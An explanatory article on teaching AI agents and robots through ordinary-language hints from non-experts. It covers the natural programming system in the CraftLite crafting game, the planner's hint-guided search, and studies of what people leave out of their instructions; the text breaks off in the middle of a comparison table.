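# Teaching AI agents new skills through non-experts' natural-language hints

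## What teaching by hints means

Teaching by hints is a way to get an AI agent (a program or robot that acts toward goals) to do something it cannot yet do. A person suggests in ordinary language how to break the task into smaller ones, and the agent works out the rest. The person needs no training in programming, robotics or machine learning. The hint may be vague, incomplete or wrong.

*Learning a Hierarchical Planner from Humans in Multiple Generations* (Hernandez Cano, Pu and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with an imaginary cooking robot that works in three kitchens. The robot already knows how to make salsa from a tomato and a red pepper. In the first kitchen, a user asks for a taco, which the robot has never made, and explains that a taco is salsa combined with meat. The robot makes the salsa, adds the meat, and remembers what it learned. The second kitchen has an avocado and a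 green pepper instead, and the user there guides the robot to make a new salsa. In the third kitchen, another user asks for a taco. The robot combines the first user's explanation of a taco with the salsa it learned from the second user, and makes a dish that neither of them described.

The taco is the robot's *goal*, a condition that someone asks it to bring about. The salsa is a *sub-goal*, a smaller goal on the way to the main one. The robot reaches sub-goals through *actions*, which are things it can do directly, such as picking up a tomato. A sequence of sub-goals and actions is a *decomposition*, and a *hint* is an informal sentence that suggests one. The *context* changes from kitchen to kitchen. It consists of the starting situation (which ingredients are on the counter) and the rules that determine what each action does. Hernandez Cano and colleagues count the goal as part of the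 context, but keeping the two separate is simpler.

To cook a meal from a hint, the robot needs a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The planner tries sequences in a model of the kitchen before the robot moves, and an automatic *goal test* returns yes or no for each result. Formally, a goal is a function that takes the sequence of states the world passes through and returns 1 or 0, so the goal and its test are the same function. Decompositions that pass go into a *library*, which the agent keeps for later use. Many agents have no planner and instead run a *policy*, a rule (usually a trained network) that picks the next action from what the agent observes. A hint can influence a policy too, but a policy alone doesn't make the agent check whether a plan works before acting on it.

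The robot needs all this machinery to handle the third kitchen. If it had saved its first taco as a fixed list of actions, the list would begin with the tomato and the red pepper and would be useless in a kitchen that had neither. Hernandez Cano and colleagues call programs brittle for this reason. Their system, natural programming, stores the taco as salsa plus meat and leaves the choice of salsa open until the robot cooks.

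### Other ways to teach the same taco

A hint is one of several kinds of help a person could give the robot in the first kitchen. They differ in what the person has to know and in who is responsible for being right.

| Form of teaching | In the first kitchen | What the person must know | Where the burden of correctness falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | "A taco is salsa and meat" | Roughly how the goal breaks up | On the planner and its goal test |
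| Command | "Pick up the tomato" | The right action at this moment | On the person |
| Program | A full list of steps, in terms the robot can run | Every step, and the robot's own vocabulary | On the person |
| Demonstration | Taking the robot through the whole recipe | How to carry the task out successfully | On the person for the performance, on the learner for what carries over |
| Rating | "Good taco" or "bad taco" | What a good result looks like | On the learner, which has to find the behavior |

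Whether a sentence is a hint or a command depends on how the agent uses it, not on its grammar. "Make salsa, then add the meat" is grammatically an order, but it works as a hint if the planner is free to try something else when the salsa turns out badly. Given to a robot that simply obeys, the same words are a command, and the robot will follow them even if they are wrong.

In natural programming, a user gives the system a goal and a free-text hint. Hernandez Cano and colleagues say that this relieves the user of having to give a correct decomposition. The user still has to choose the right goal, since a robot given the wrong one will make the wrong dish even if it makes no mistakes. An expert also has to write the tests that check whether a goal has been met. In the 2023 system, the goals came from a fixed set of items, each with an obvious test. Matching what a person means to what the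 system takes the goal to be is harder when the set of goals is large and complicated, and Hernandez Cano and colleagues call this an open problem.

Teaching by demonstration requires a different skill. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) turns a few successful demonstrations into stored robot skills without retraining the underlying model, so demonstration takes much less work than it used to. But somebody still has to get the robot through the task, and a person who knows what goes into a taco may have no idea how to steer a robot arm.

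A rating is the easiest of the five to give, but it also carries the least information. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, Ling and Fidler (2017) describe a program that captions a photograph as a cat on a sidewalk. A low score doesn't show which part of the caption is wrong. The sentence "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat" identifies the error and corrects it.

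### Why breaking a goal up helps

If an agent has 10 possible actions and a task's solution is 12 steps long, there are 10^12 possible sequences. A planner with no guidance may have to try most of them. At a million a second, trying them all takes more than eleven days.

Now suppose someone names three sub-goals, each four steps beyond the one before, the last being the finished task. Each stretch has 10^4 possible sequences. The planner can settle one stretch before starting the next, so the counts add instead of multiplying, for a total of 3 × 10^4. At the same speed, the search takes three hundredths of a second. In general, with *b* actions and *n* steps, splitting the task into *k* equal stretches reduces the search from *b^n* sequences to *k* × *b^(n/k)*. The idea goes back to the beginnings of AI research. Around the end of 1958, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of research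 aims at MIT, McCarthy and Minsky wrote of replacing one enormous search with "a hierarchy of searches over simpler spaces".

By this arithmetic, even a sketchy hint can shorten the search a lot. One correct halfway point cuts the 12-step search by a factor of 500,000, to 2 × 10^6 sequences. Where the sub-goals fall matters more than how many there are. Two sub-goals at steps 2 and 4 leave a last stretch of eight steps, which has 10^8 possible sequences and accounts for nearly all of the remaining search. A person who names all 12 steps has in effect written a program, and the agent has nothing left to search for.

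All of these savings depend on sub-goals that the agent can reach from its current state and that the planner can check. If the kitchen has nothing to make salsa from, the sub-goal "make the salsa" sends the planner through all 10,000 sequences of the first stretch without finding one that works. If the planner has no test for the sub-goal at step 4, it can't tell when the first stretch is over. It then has to search the first two stretches as a single stretch of eight steps, which brings the search back up to 10^8 sequences.

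The sub-goal also has to lie on a path to the goal. A sub-goal can sound right and pass its own test, yet still leave the agent stuck. For example, a robot that puts the only meat in the house into a salsa can no longer make a taco. The sum of 3 × 10^4 assumes that the agent can start toward the next sub-goal no matter how it reached the previous one. Where that is false, the planner may have to go back and find another way to reach the earlier sub-goal, so the stretches between sub-goals are no longer independent.

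The figures are for blind search, the worst case. A planner with a reasonably good estimate of which actions are promising starts from far fewer than 10^12 candidates, so a hint saves it less.

### From the advice taker to learning from decomposition

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed the advice taker, a program whose behavior a person could improve just by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. McCarthy's premise was that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. Ordinary programming uses imperative sentences, which give commands. McCarthy wanted to use declarative sentences, which describe the situation and leave the machine to draw the consequences. Declarative sentences can build on facts the machine already has, and their order matters less, so the speaker can add an afterthought. "A taco is salsa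 and meat" is a declarative sentence in this sense.

In McCarthy's worked example, a man sitting at his desk wants to be at the airport. The program is supposed to deduce from sixteen premises that he should walk to the car and drive. The premises include where the man and the car are, that one can walk around the home, and that one can drive within the county. McCarthy had only a tentative answer to how the program would pick those sixteen out of everything it knew, and programming had not begun. The advice also had to be in formal logic, which rules out most people as advisers. A deeper difference from hints is that deduction takes its premises as true, so a false one leads to a bad plan.

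Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error from numerical rewards, suited advice better because the agent can find out when advice is poor. In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik had an observer watch the learner and make occasional suggestions in a simple programming language. Their method inserted these small programs directly into the agent's utility function, which scores its options, and later trial and error refined them. In a fuller study, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), they reported that good advice raised the expected reward at any stage of training, and that further advice could raise it again.

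In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues aimed to let people give advice in plain English. Their learners were three simulated soccer players who had to keep the ball from two opponents in a 20-meter square. One piece of advice was to hold the ball if no opponent was within 8 meters. Whenever that was the case, the system added a fixed 2 points to the value of holding the ball. Advice against an action subtracted 2 points from its value. The players' own estimates kept changing with experience and could eventually outweigh these adjustments, so the players could in effect unlearn the advice.

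The results were mixed. The advice to hold and the advice to pass into an undefended quarter of the field both helped. Advice to pass along an open lane helped less, and a warning against passes along the edge brought no consistent benefit. Combinations of rules typically beat no advice but did worse than single rules, possibly because rules that recommended different actions canceled each other out. The evidence is weak, with only five training runs per rule. It also does not show whether advice in English would work, because the researchers wrote the four rules in a formal coaching language. A separate translator, still in development, got about a third of new sentences completely right. Rules like these also specify what to do in a given situation, whereas a hint describes how a goal breaks into parts.

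Interactive task learning combines a person's instruction with the agent's own search. The agent learns a new task in real time, often from a single explanation. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated kitchen robot that learns this way. The instructor states a goal, such as putting a plastic bottle in the bin, and the robot searches for actions that achieve it. If the search reaches its depth limit, the robot asks what to do next. The instructor answers "Pick up the plastic bottle", the robot does so, and the search resumes one step closer to the goal. Kirk and colleagues judge search to be practical only when there are few available actions and solutions are short. They rate human instruction as strong on everything except the time and attention it takes from the instructor.

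The closest forerunner of natural programming, *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang, 2020), left out the search. It let users define a new phrase by breaking it into phrases the system already understood, an approach the paper calls learning from decomposition. In a simulated household, the system starts with six kinds of action (go to, pick up, open, close, turn on or off, put). When a user types "wash the coffee mug", the system replies that it does not understand. The user then gives simpler instructions, such as going to the mug and picking it up, then going to the sink and putting it inside, until the job is done. The system then shows the user the phrase it could not interpret, and the user marks which of the later actions the phrase stood for. Before storing the definition, the system replaces the mug with a blank so that "wash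 the tomato" will also work.

Twenty crowd workers tried this system on five household tasks each. Karamcheti and colleagues divided the number of phrases a worker typed by the number of basic actions the task required, so a ratio below 1 means that teaching reduced the number of phrases needed. After five tasks the average was only slightly below 1, and most people were still typing basic commands. The ratio fell to about 0.2 on one of the more complex kinds of task, which involved cooling an object and took at least 12 basic commands. Only three workers did that task, and Karamcheti and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from it. To explain the small average drop, they suggest that short tasks are quicker to spell out than to teach, and that users did not fully trust the system. Users could not see what it had learned, and after a misunderstanding they went back to phrases they were sure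 of.

Karamcheti and colleagues give an example of how such a lesson goes wrong. A user teaches the system to "wash the spoon" and then asks it to wash the table, so it goes to the sink to put the table in it. The lesson has produced another brittle program, a list of actions stored under a phrase, with no test for whether anything is clean and no other way of washing to try. The user no longer needs a programming language, but still has to teach the right steps.

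More recent systems differ mainly in who breaks down the task and what checks the result. In *ProVox* (2025), users teach a robot named behaviors in language before they start working with it, so that teaching does not delay the task. *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) has a language model break down the task instead. The model turns a novice's typed request into a robot program, at first using five basic functions. A second model checks whether the program meets the request and, if not, returns criticism for up to five rounds. An algorithm then turns sequences that recur across the accepted programs into named skills. In tests that included a study with 12 people who had little or no background in robotics or programming, Woods and Seifi found better success rates and less effort for the user. The second model serves the same purpose as the goal test in the taco kitchen, but it checks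 the program before the robot moves, so it can accept a program that looks correct but fails when run.

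## What people's hints contain and what they leave out

Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested natural programming in a crafting game, where players combine items to make new ones. One hint printed in their appendix is "make clock with gears and cables". It names the two ingredients of a clock but not how to get them. It also uses "gears" when the recipe needs only one, and "cables" when the game has only wire. Another person would understand the hint at once, but a program has to resolve these gaps and mismatches before it can make a clock.

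### Seven kinds of defect

Each hint below is something a person might plausibly tell the taco robot.

| Defect | Example | The trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | "Combine the meat with the salsa" | The meat is still raw |
| Superfluous step | "Go to the counter, then pick up the tomato" | Picking up the tomato already involves going to it |
| Wrong order | "Put the salsa on the meat, then fry the meat" | The salsa ends up in the frying pan |
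| Vague term | "Use plenty of salsa" | The robot has no measure of "plenty" |
| Wrong level of detail | "Make something Mexican", or "Close your gripper by two centimeters" | The first leaves the whole task to do, and the second covers a single motion |
| True only in the speaker's situation | "Get the avocado from the fruit bowl" | This kitchen keeps its avocados in the fridge |
| False belief about the environment | "There's meat in the fridge" | Somebody ate it last night |

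The robot can't tell the last two apart, because in both cases it goes to a place and finds nothing there. But the person with the fruit bowl was right about their own kitchen and would probably correct the hint on seeing this one, while the person who thinks there is meat is wrong about the kitchen they are standing in. The crafting game creates the fruit-bowl problem by design. Each of its 25 craftable items has two possible recipes, and the game randomly picks which one applies, so a hint that is true for one player can be false for another.

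Hints are meant to be incomplete, so omitting a step is a fault only when the agent has no way to fill the gap. For example, if a hint about cooking meat doesn't mention frying, a planner that knows how to fry may find the missing step by searching, while a policy that acts directly on the hint may serve the meat raw.

### People spell out less as tasks get longer

In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured what people leave unsaid. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a policy that turns camera images and a sentence into robot movements. Fifty college students aged 20 to 27, with no robotics experience, watched videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks with household objects, such as putting a banana in a bowl. For each video, they wrote what they would say to get another person to do the same thing, producing 750 instructions in total. Xu and Wu chose a human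 listener because people who think they are talking to a robot may become unnaturally literal.

They then broke each task into events, such as moving one object to one place. Each event has an action, an object and a destination. They counted how many of these components an instruction mentioned, and how many it stated directly, meaning the listener could understand them without looking at the scene. They also counted how many events the instruction described separately. "Put all the fruit in the bowl" describes one event, even if there are three pieces of fruit to move.

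| Events in the task | Average words | Components mentioned | Components stated directly | Events described separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| 2 | 12.7 | 86% | 58% | 66% |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 74% | 27% | 21% |

The work at least tripled from the first row to the last, but the instructions grew by only about three quarters. The students mostly left out details that a human listener could easily fill in, so laziness alone doesn't explain the gap. When a task had several steps and each object needed its own mention, 63% of instructions listed the moves one by one, compared with only 12% when a rule covered the whole task, such as putting every black object in the bin.

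The last column is the worrying one for teaching by hints, because a hint is supposed to supply the breakdown into parts. But the students had no reason to think their listener needed that breakdown. Someone whose robot has just failed and who knows it needs help with the steps might well give more of them.

People still seem to be imprecise even when they talk to a robot. In *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), 20 participants each looked at 50 scenes and gave a robot directions. They often got the task roughly right but left out exact details of place or time. In a test of 100 episodes, the robot scored 0.72 for finding its target with directions in this style, and 0.78 with more detailed ones from a language model.

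### Which omissions robots could not recover from

Xu and Wu also tested three robot policies on 120 simulated tasks, with 10 attempts for each task and type of instruction. A language model wrote the instructions in the same forms the students had used, which let the researchers change one feature at a time. When 20 other people had to pick the human-written instruction from a matched pair, they were right 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing.

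The best of the three policies, π0.5, succeeded in 38.0% of attempts when the instruction stated everything. Its success rate fell by only 2.8 percentage points when the instruction described objects indirectly ("the yellow fruit" for a banana), and by 4.5 points when it gave the result instead of the action ("the banana should be in the bowl"). The rate fell by 11.1 points when the instruction left out the objects and destinations, and by 15.2 points when it gave only a purpose, such as wanting a clear table. The policy could often infer a detail from the scene or the rest of the sentence, but it was much worse at inferring what the person wanted done.

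π0.5 also had trouble breaking a task into steps on its own. On tasks with several events, it succeeded 23.5% of the time when the instruction listed every event and 13.1% of the time when the instruction used a collective phrase such as "all the fruit". The other two policies showed the same pattern. People are less likely to list the steps of longer tasks, where these policies need the list most.

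Better instructions would solve only part of the problem, since π0.5 failed in most attempts even when it had all the information. Success also depended on how the robot received the steps. On the longer tasks, the weakest policy, π0-FAST, succeeded 8.2% of the time when it received the full list at once and 19.5% when it received the same commands one by one. So even when a person lists every step, it helps to have a program that tracks the steps and gives them to the robot one at a time.

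### Steps that nobody needs

People who have to spell out a whole plan, by contrast, tend to include more steps than necessary. For *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) recruited 61 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and showed them a map of a hospital with a delivery robot. The participants first described a task in their own words, then built a step-by-step plan for it from a menu of actions. Thirty of them had a fixed goal, which was to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor. The other 31 chose their own tasks. A program then removed every step that a later step already implied, such as going to the medicine before picking it up.

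Plans lost about half their steps, with the average length falling from 9.5 actions to 4.5 among those that reached the fixed goal and from 5.9 to 3.1 among those for self-chosen tasks. One participant said they were very specific because people often mess up otherwise, and a robot would probably mess up even more.

The extra steps did little harm while the hospital stayed as it was, but they did more when it changed. For the fixed goal, the robot needed 22.3 steps to carry out the original plans and 20.0 for the shortened ones. When Li and Porfirio moved the items around, it needed 25.1 and 19.6. They give the example of a robot told to go to room 1201 and hand a patient some medication. If it meets the patient in the hallway, it still goes to the room first and then comes back.

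Words that suggest a sequence are just as hard to interpret. The fixed goal set no order for the two deliveries, yet 77% of the participants who had it used words such as "then" or "next". Some did intend an order, including one who thought it more essential that the patient get the medicine before any files went to staff. Others may have used these words only to link parts of a sentence, and a robot can't tell the difference from the word alone.

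The deleted steps are also open to doubt, because a step can matter to the person who asked for it even if it isn't needed to reach the goal. When Li and Porfirio let people review the shortened plans, 40% of those who had chosen their own tasks put at least one step back.

Extra detail didn't guarantee a correct plan. Seven of the 28 usable plans for the fixed goal missed part or all of it, even though participants could see the goal stated in a single sentence.

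### A preference for parts that repeat

Many of these choices may begin before a person puts anything into words. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried to make people's mental plans visible in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*. Their 171 online participants, who had taken at most three college programming courses, wrote programs to guide a robot around a grid and switch on lights. They built the programs from five basic actions, such as walking and turning, and could save a sequence as a block to reuse. Each participant was given 10 puzzles and earned a larger bonus for shorter programs.

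People cared about minimizing both the robot's steps and the program's length, but neither goal fully explained what they wrote. In one puzzle, 59 people wrote a program in which the robot took 18 steps, and only one person wrote an equally short program that took 15. The popular program used the same block three times, while the other used its block twice. In another puzzle, 19 people wrote a 16-instruction program that relied on one repeated block. Only three wrote a 15-instruction program that produced exactly the same movements, even though the shorter program earned a larger bonus.

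Correa and colleagues explain this with a model in which past use makes further use more likely. Suppose a program has used blocks *n* times, and one particular block *n_k* times. The next block will be that one with probability *n_k* / (*n* + *α*), or a new block with probability *α* / (*n* + *α*). The constant *α* sets how readily people create new blocks, and the best fit to the data was 4.23. With that value, a block that accounts for all three uses so far has a 41% chance of being next, and one that accounts for all six uses so far has a 59% chance. This model predicted people's programs better than step count or program length did, and adding step count to it improved the prediction further.

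The participants were writing complete programs, so the results are only indirect evidence about hints. If people choose sub-goals in the same way, they will favor reusable parts over parts that make the search shortest. A planner would benefit most from sub-goals that divide the work evenly, and a preference for reuse doesn't make such sub-goals likely. But people who wrote the common programs finished faster and needed fewer test runs, so the familiar way of dividing a task may be the one people can describe with the fewest mistakes.

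### What clarifying questions can repair

An agent can ask what a vague hint means. Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, built a phone assistant called PUMICE that does this. They began by asking 58 crowd workers, 41 of them non-programmers, how they would tell an assistant to do different things under different conditions. They showed the tasks as pictures with little text so that people had to use their own words.

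A third of the people who saw only the pictures used unclear conditions, such as "if it is daytime", although the researchers had just shown them an example with a precise one. Among people who also saw an app screen showing relevant information, such as the current time, 9% did. An agent may therefore get a better hint by showing the person concrete values before they speak. Li and colleagues also examined 39 descriptions for missing alternatives. In 18% of them, the user didn't say what to do if the condition was false, even though the assistant needed that instruction. Another 33% left it out where a human listener would have guessed it.

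PUMICE deals with unclear terms recursively, asking about each one until it reaches something it can look up or do. When a user says "If it's hot, order a cup of Iced Cappuccino", it recognizes a condition and an action but can't interpret either. It asks how to tell whether it is hot, and the user answers that it is hot when the temperature is above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. PUMICE then asks how to find the temperature, and the user opens a weather app and points to the number. The user then shows it how to order the drink. Finally, PUMICE asks what to do if it is not hot. If the user later mentions a hot oven, PUMICE asks whether "hot" means the same thing there.

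Today's language models wouldn't have to be taught how to find the temperature. They would still have to ask questions such as which temperature a particular person calls hot, because general knowledge can't answer them.

In a lab test, 10 people each used PUMICE to automate four tasks. All of them succeeded, taking 19 to 25 minutes for all four. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the general public, because six of the 10 were university students and four had programming experience. Everyone also watched a worked example first, was told to explain things in terms of what apps display, and kept trying until the result was right. One participant complained that teaching took too long for something he could do himself "with 5 taps".

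Questions work less well when the speaker is confidently mistaken. PUMICE asks one when it meets an unknown phrase, when the user gives a condition without saying what to do otherwise, or when the user rejects its interpretation. A clear but false statement triggers no question. Suppose a user wants an alarm for days when the drive to work is slow, but points to the cycling time on the map by mistake. PUMICE accepts the cycling time because it is a duration, the type of value the condition needs. It confirms each new concept with the user and offers an undo button, but a user who still believes the number is the driving time will say yes. Li and colleagues did not test this case. The errors they report were mostly sentences the system misheard or misread, which users could see and fix.

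Asking people to review their own plans has a similar weakness. In *Distill*, as many plans fell short of the goal after participants reviewed them as before. Participants only had to say which of the listed steps mattered, so they had little reason to think about steps that weren't listed. PUMICE can prompt users for a missing "otherwise" because every condition has a place for one, but most plans have no empty slot to show that a step is missing.

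It is unclear how often people hold false beliefs about the environment, because these studies gave them little chance to. Xu and Wu's students had just watched the robot succeed, and Li and Porfirio's participants had an accurate map. At home, people rely on memory. If a user is sure there is meat in the fridge but there isn't, asking where the meat is will only get the same wrong answer, and the robot will have to open the fridge to find out.

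## How a planner searches for a plan that fits a hint

A planner with an accurate model of the kitchen can simulate looking in the fridge without moving the robot. In natural programming, the planner uses the user's hint to help decide which plans to simulate first, and it accepts a plan that passes the goal test.

### The rules of CraftLite

CraftLite, the crafting game used by Hernandez Cano and colleagues, has 29 items. Four are raw materials (wood, stone, wool and grass), and the player has to craft the other 25. The player does this by placing items in two input slots and then taking the craft action, which uses up the inputs and adds the new item to the inventory. The game has 30 actions, one for placing each of the 29 items and one for crafting.

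Each player has a recipe book that shows which of two recipes applies to each item. A stick, for example, takes a plank and either stone or wood, depending on the book. There are 2^25 possible books, about 34 million, so two players will almost never have the same one. But their books agree on half the recipes on average, so an agent can reuse much of what it learns from one player with the next.

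Recipes also build on one another. The most complex item takes up to 87 actions, depending on the book, or 29 rounds of placing two items and crafting. There are 30^87 sequences of that length, or about 3 × 10^128, so blind search cannot realistically find the right one.

### What the user knows and the planner doesn't

Hernandez Cano and colleagues call the general problem generational learning under changing contexts. Users *u_1*, …, *u_n* work with the same agent, one after another. Each user *u_i* has a goal *g_i*, a starting state *s_i* and a transition function *t_i*, which gives the state that results from taking any action in any state. In CraftLite, the recipe book determines *t_i*. All users share the same sets of possible states and actions. If *r_i* is the reward the agent earns with user *i*, the aim is to maximize *r_1* + … + *r_n*. The agent therefore does better if what it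 learns from early users also helps with later ones.

The formal model treats a user as a function:

*u*: (*g*, *s*, *t*) → (*g*, hint)

The user sees the goal, the current state and the rules, but gives the agent only the goal and a hint. The user can read the recipe book, while the planner can only try actions in simulation and observe the results. A hint such as "make clock with gears and cables" tells the planner a little of what the user has read.

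The player types the hint and can pick the goal from a menu. If the player doesn't pick one, the system finds the stored hint most similar to the new one and suggests that stored hint's goal, which the player can accept or reject.

The simulation follows the same rules as the game, and no action has a random outcome, so a plan that works in simulation also works in the game. A household robot would not have this guarantee. If its model of the kitchen still included meat that was no longer in the fridge, the planner could accept a plan that required the meat.

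### The search procedure

Natural programming is a kind of hierarchical planning. In the best-known form, hierarchical task network planning, an algorithm breaks a large task into smaller ones until only executable actions remain (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026, *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*). The algorithm uses a library of *methods*, each giving one way to break up one task. An expert usually has to write these methods in advance.

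Hernandez Cano and colleagues compare their search to MAXQ, a hierarchical form of reinforcement learning that has the same requirement. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), the programmer defines the subtasks and decides which of them can call which others. Dietterich hoped that later research would automate most of this work. Natural programming instead collects the sub-goals from the requests of people who just want something made.

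An earlier workshop paper, *Building Community Driven Libraries of Natural Programs* (Hernandez Cano, Pu and colleagues, 2023), gives the clearest account of the search. In plain pseudocode:

```
SOLVE(task, state):
    if task is a single action:
        return the state it leads to in simulation

    for each sequence of steps the proposer suggests for task:
        current = state
        for each step in the sequence:
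            current = SOLVE(step, current)
            if current is FAIL:
                go on to the next sequence
        if current passes the goal test for task:
            return current

    return FAIL
```

The *proposer* is the part of the planner that decides which decompositions to try and in what order. When a step is a sub-goal, the planner decomposes it in the same way, until every step is an action. For the user's request, the planner tries sequences of one step, then two, and so on up to a maximum length. It stops when it finds a solution or runs out of sequences or time. In the experiment with people, the time limit was 30 seconds, and players could cancel sooner.

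Each sub-goal has its own test, so the planner detects that it has failed to make a stick before it tries to make a pickaxe from one. But making a stick can use up the only plank, which a later step needs, and still pass the test.

The pseudocode uses the first successful way of making a stick and discards the whole sequence if a later step fails. The software that people used instead keeps a stack of partial plans. When it reaches an unsolved sub-goal, it adds a copy of the plan to the stack for each known way of achieving that sub-goal. If one copy fails later, the others are still available, including any that make the stick without a plank. The software also saves partial results so it doesn't have to simulate the same opening steps again.

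### How the hint affects the first split

The proposer consists of two procedures. The *outer proposer* uses the hint to suggest how to split up the user's request. The *inner proposer* handles the sub-goals below that split, without using hints.

The outer proposer has to connect what people type with what the library contains. It uses a language model that converts a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If φ(*x*) is the vector for text *x*, the distance between a sequence of steps and a hint is

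*d* = ‖φ(name_1 + … + name_i) − φ(hint)‖

where the plus signs mean joining the names of the steps into one text. The planner should try sequences with a small *d* first. The formula as printed in the paper makes a sequence's probability proportional to *d*, which would favor the worst matches, but the text has closer matches ranking higher.

This lets the planner use the hint "make clock with gears and cables" in a game that has no cables. A stored entry about wire should be closer to that hint than one about bread, so the planner can try wire early without a rule equating "wire" with "cables".

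In the system that people used, the outer proposer was simpler. It scored each library entry separately by adding the similarity between the entry's stored hint and the new hint to a score for how recent the entry was. It kept the 12 highest-scoring entries, added the game's basic actions, and went through the possible sequences in order.

With 30 actions, that makes 42 building blocks, which can form about 3.1 million four-step sequences. The order in which the planner tries the blocks matters a lot, because each block it tries before the correct first step adds another 42^3 = 74,088 four-step sequences to search. The actual number is lower, since an impossible first step rules out every sequence that begins with it.

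The cutoff also matters because an entry in 13th place can't be a step in the user's request, however long the planner runs, although it may still appear further down as part of another entry. Meneguzzi and colleagues used gentler guidance. They had language models write functions that estimate how much work a partial plan still needs, and their planner used the estimates to choose what to explore next. It never discarded an option because of a poor estimate, so a bad function could slow the search but not rule out a solution.

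Meneguzzi and colleagues also tested whether written hints helped the language model that wrote these functions. The hints described the main bottleneck in each type of problem and what a good estimate should take into account. With the hints, the planner solved no more problems, but it examined fewer partial plans on about three quarters of the problems it could solve with or without them. The hints came from the researchers' own development work, so the result doesn't show how well a novice's hints would work. It fits the idea that a hint can save search effort even when the planner would have found a solution without it.

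Hernandez Cano and colleagues also tried language models as outer proposers. The model received the hint, the available actions and sub-goals, and some similar entries from the library. In one version, the model had to propose ten decompositions, five with sub-goals and five without. The similarity search ran at the same time, and the system took whichever answer worked first. In simulations, adding OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave the best results, while adding gpt-3.5-turbo made little difference. But the similarity search was usually faster, and people in pilot studies rarely waited long enough for the language model to answer, so the main experiment used similarity alone. That choice reflects the speed of the models in 2023 and the simplicity of the game. Hernandez Cano and colleagues expected language models to be more useful where users would wait longer or tasks had a more complex structure.

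### How the planner fills in the rest

For each sub-goal, the inner proposer looks up every stored decomposition that has achieved it. It ignores the hints attached to them because they may be out of date. For example, a hint may describe making sticks from stone when the current recipe requires wood.

Ignoring language also saves time, which matters because the planner may have to consult the inner proposer many times in a single search. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025), querying a language model took several seconds and applying a stored method took a few hundred nanoseconds, so applying a method was millions of times faster.

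The inner proposer ranks the decompositions it finds by a weighted score:

score = 0.8 × recency + 0.2 × frequency

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest candidate to 1 for the newest. Frequency, also from 0 to 1, reflects how often the decomposition appears in the library. Hernandez Cano and colleagues chose the weights with a small automated search and some manual tuning.

Recency gets most of the weight because a new entry may well come from the current session, where the recipe book is the same. Frequency is meant to favor decompositions that are easy to reuse. One stored way of making clay produces sand twice, although the recipe calls for it only once. It passes the goal test because it produces clay, but the extra step makes it slower and more likely to fail.

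With these weights, frequency rarely changes the order. With two candidates, the newer one always goes first, since it scores at least 0.8 and the older one at most 0.2. An older candidate can rank above a newer one only if their recency scores are less than 0.25 apart, which takes at least six candidates if those scores are evenly spaced.

The inner proposer also skips circular decompositions, such as one that requires a stick to make a stick.

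### One request from start to finish

Suppose a player wants clay, which takes sand and a pickaxe. The pickaxe takes a stick and stone, and in this player's recipe book the stick takes wood and a plank. The player already has sand, a plank, wood and stone. The library has no entry for clay, but it has one for a pickaxe and two for a stick, an older one that uses wood and a newer one that uses stone. The recipes are from the real game, but the library is invented.

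The player chooses clay as the goal and types "make clay with sand and a pickaxe".

1. The outer proposer compares the hint with the stored ones. The pickaxe entry ranks high because the new hint mentions a pickaxe.
2. The planner tries sequences of one, two and three steps. None of them can produce clay, since the player needs a pickaxe, two placements and a craft action.
3. Among the four-step sequences, the planner reaches "get a pickaxe, place the sand, place the pickaxe, craft". The first step is a sub-goal, so the planner works on that.
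4. The inner proposer finds the stored decomposition for a pickaxe: "get a stick, place the stick, place the stone, craft". This also begins with a sub-goal.
5. There are two ways to get a stick, and the planner tries the newer one first. It places stone and a plank and crafts, but under the current recipes nothing comes out. The test for having a stick returns 0.
6. The planner tries the older way, with wood and a plank. This time it gets a stick, and the test returns 1. The plank is still available because the failed attempt took place only in simulation.
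7. The planner returns to the pickaxe, which now passes its test, and then to the clay, which passes too. The agent carries out the resulting plan of nine actions in the game.

There are about 20 trillion possible sequences of nine actions. The 42 building blocks can form about 3.2 million sequences of up to four steps, although a single sequence may involve several attempts at its sub-goals. The player didn't mention a stick or need to know how to make one.

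Afterwards, the planner adds each piece of the nine-action plan to the library separately: how to get clay from sand and a pickaxe, how to get a pickaxe from a stick and stone, and how to get a stick from wood and a plank. The next time the planner needs a stick, the wood version should come first, because it worked most recently.

### Why fixed programs get stuck

Hernandez Cano and colleagues compared natural programming with two other ways of teaching an agent to play CraftLite. In *direct programming*, players write the programs themselves by dragging blocks into a list. Each block is a basic action or a program someone has saved to the library, which players can search by name. The programs have no variables or conditions, so they work like macros. Every program must have a unique name because the system cannot choose between two programs for the same thing.

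In *direct synthesis*, players use the same screen as in natural programming and give a goal and a hint. The system searches for a sequence of stored programs that reaches the goal, using the same kind of proposer and the same goal test. But each program it stores is a fixed list of actions.

| | Direct programming | Direct synthesis | Natural programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the player provides | A program | A goal and a hint | A goal and a hint |
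| Who finds the steps | The player | The system | The system |
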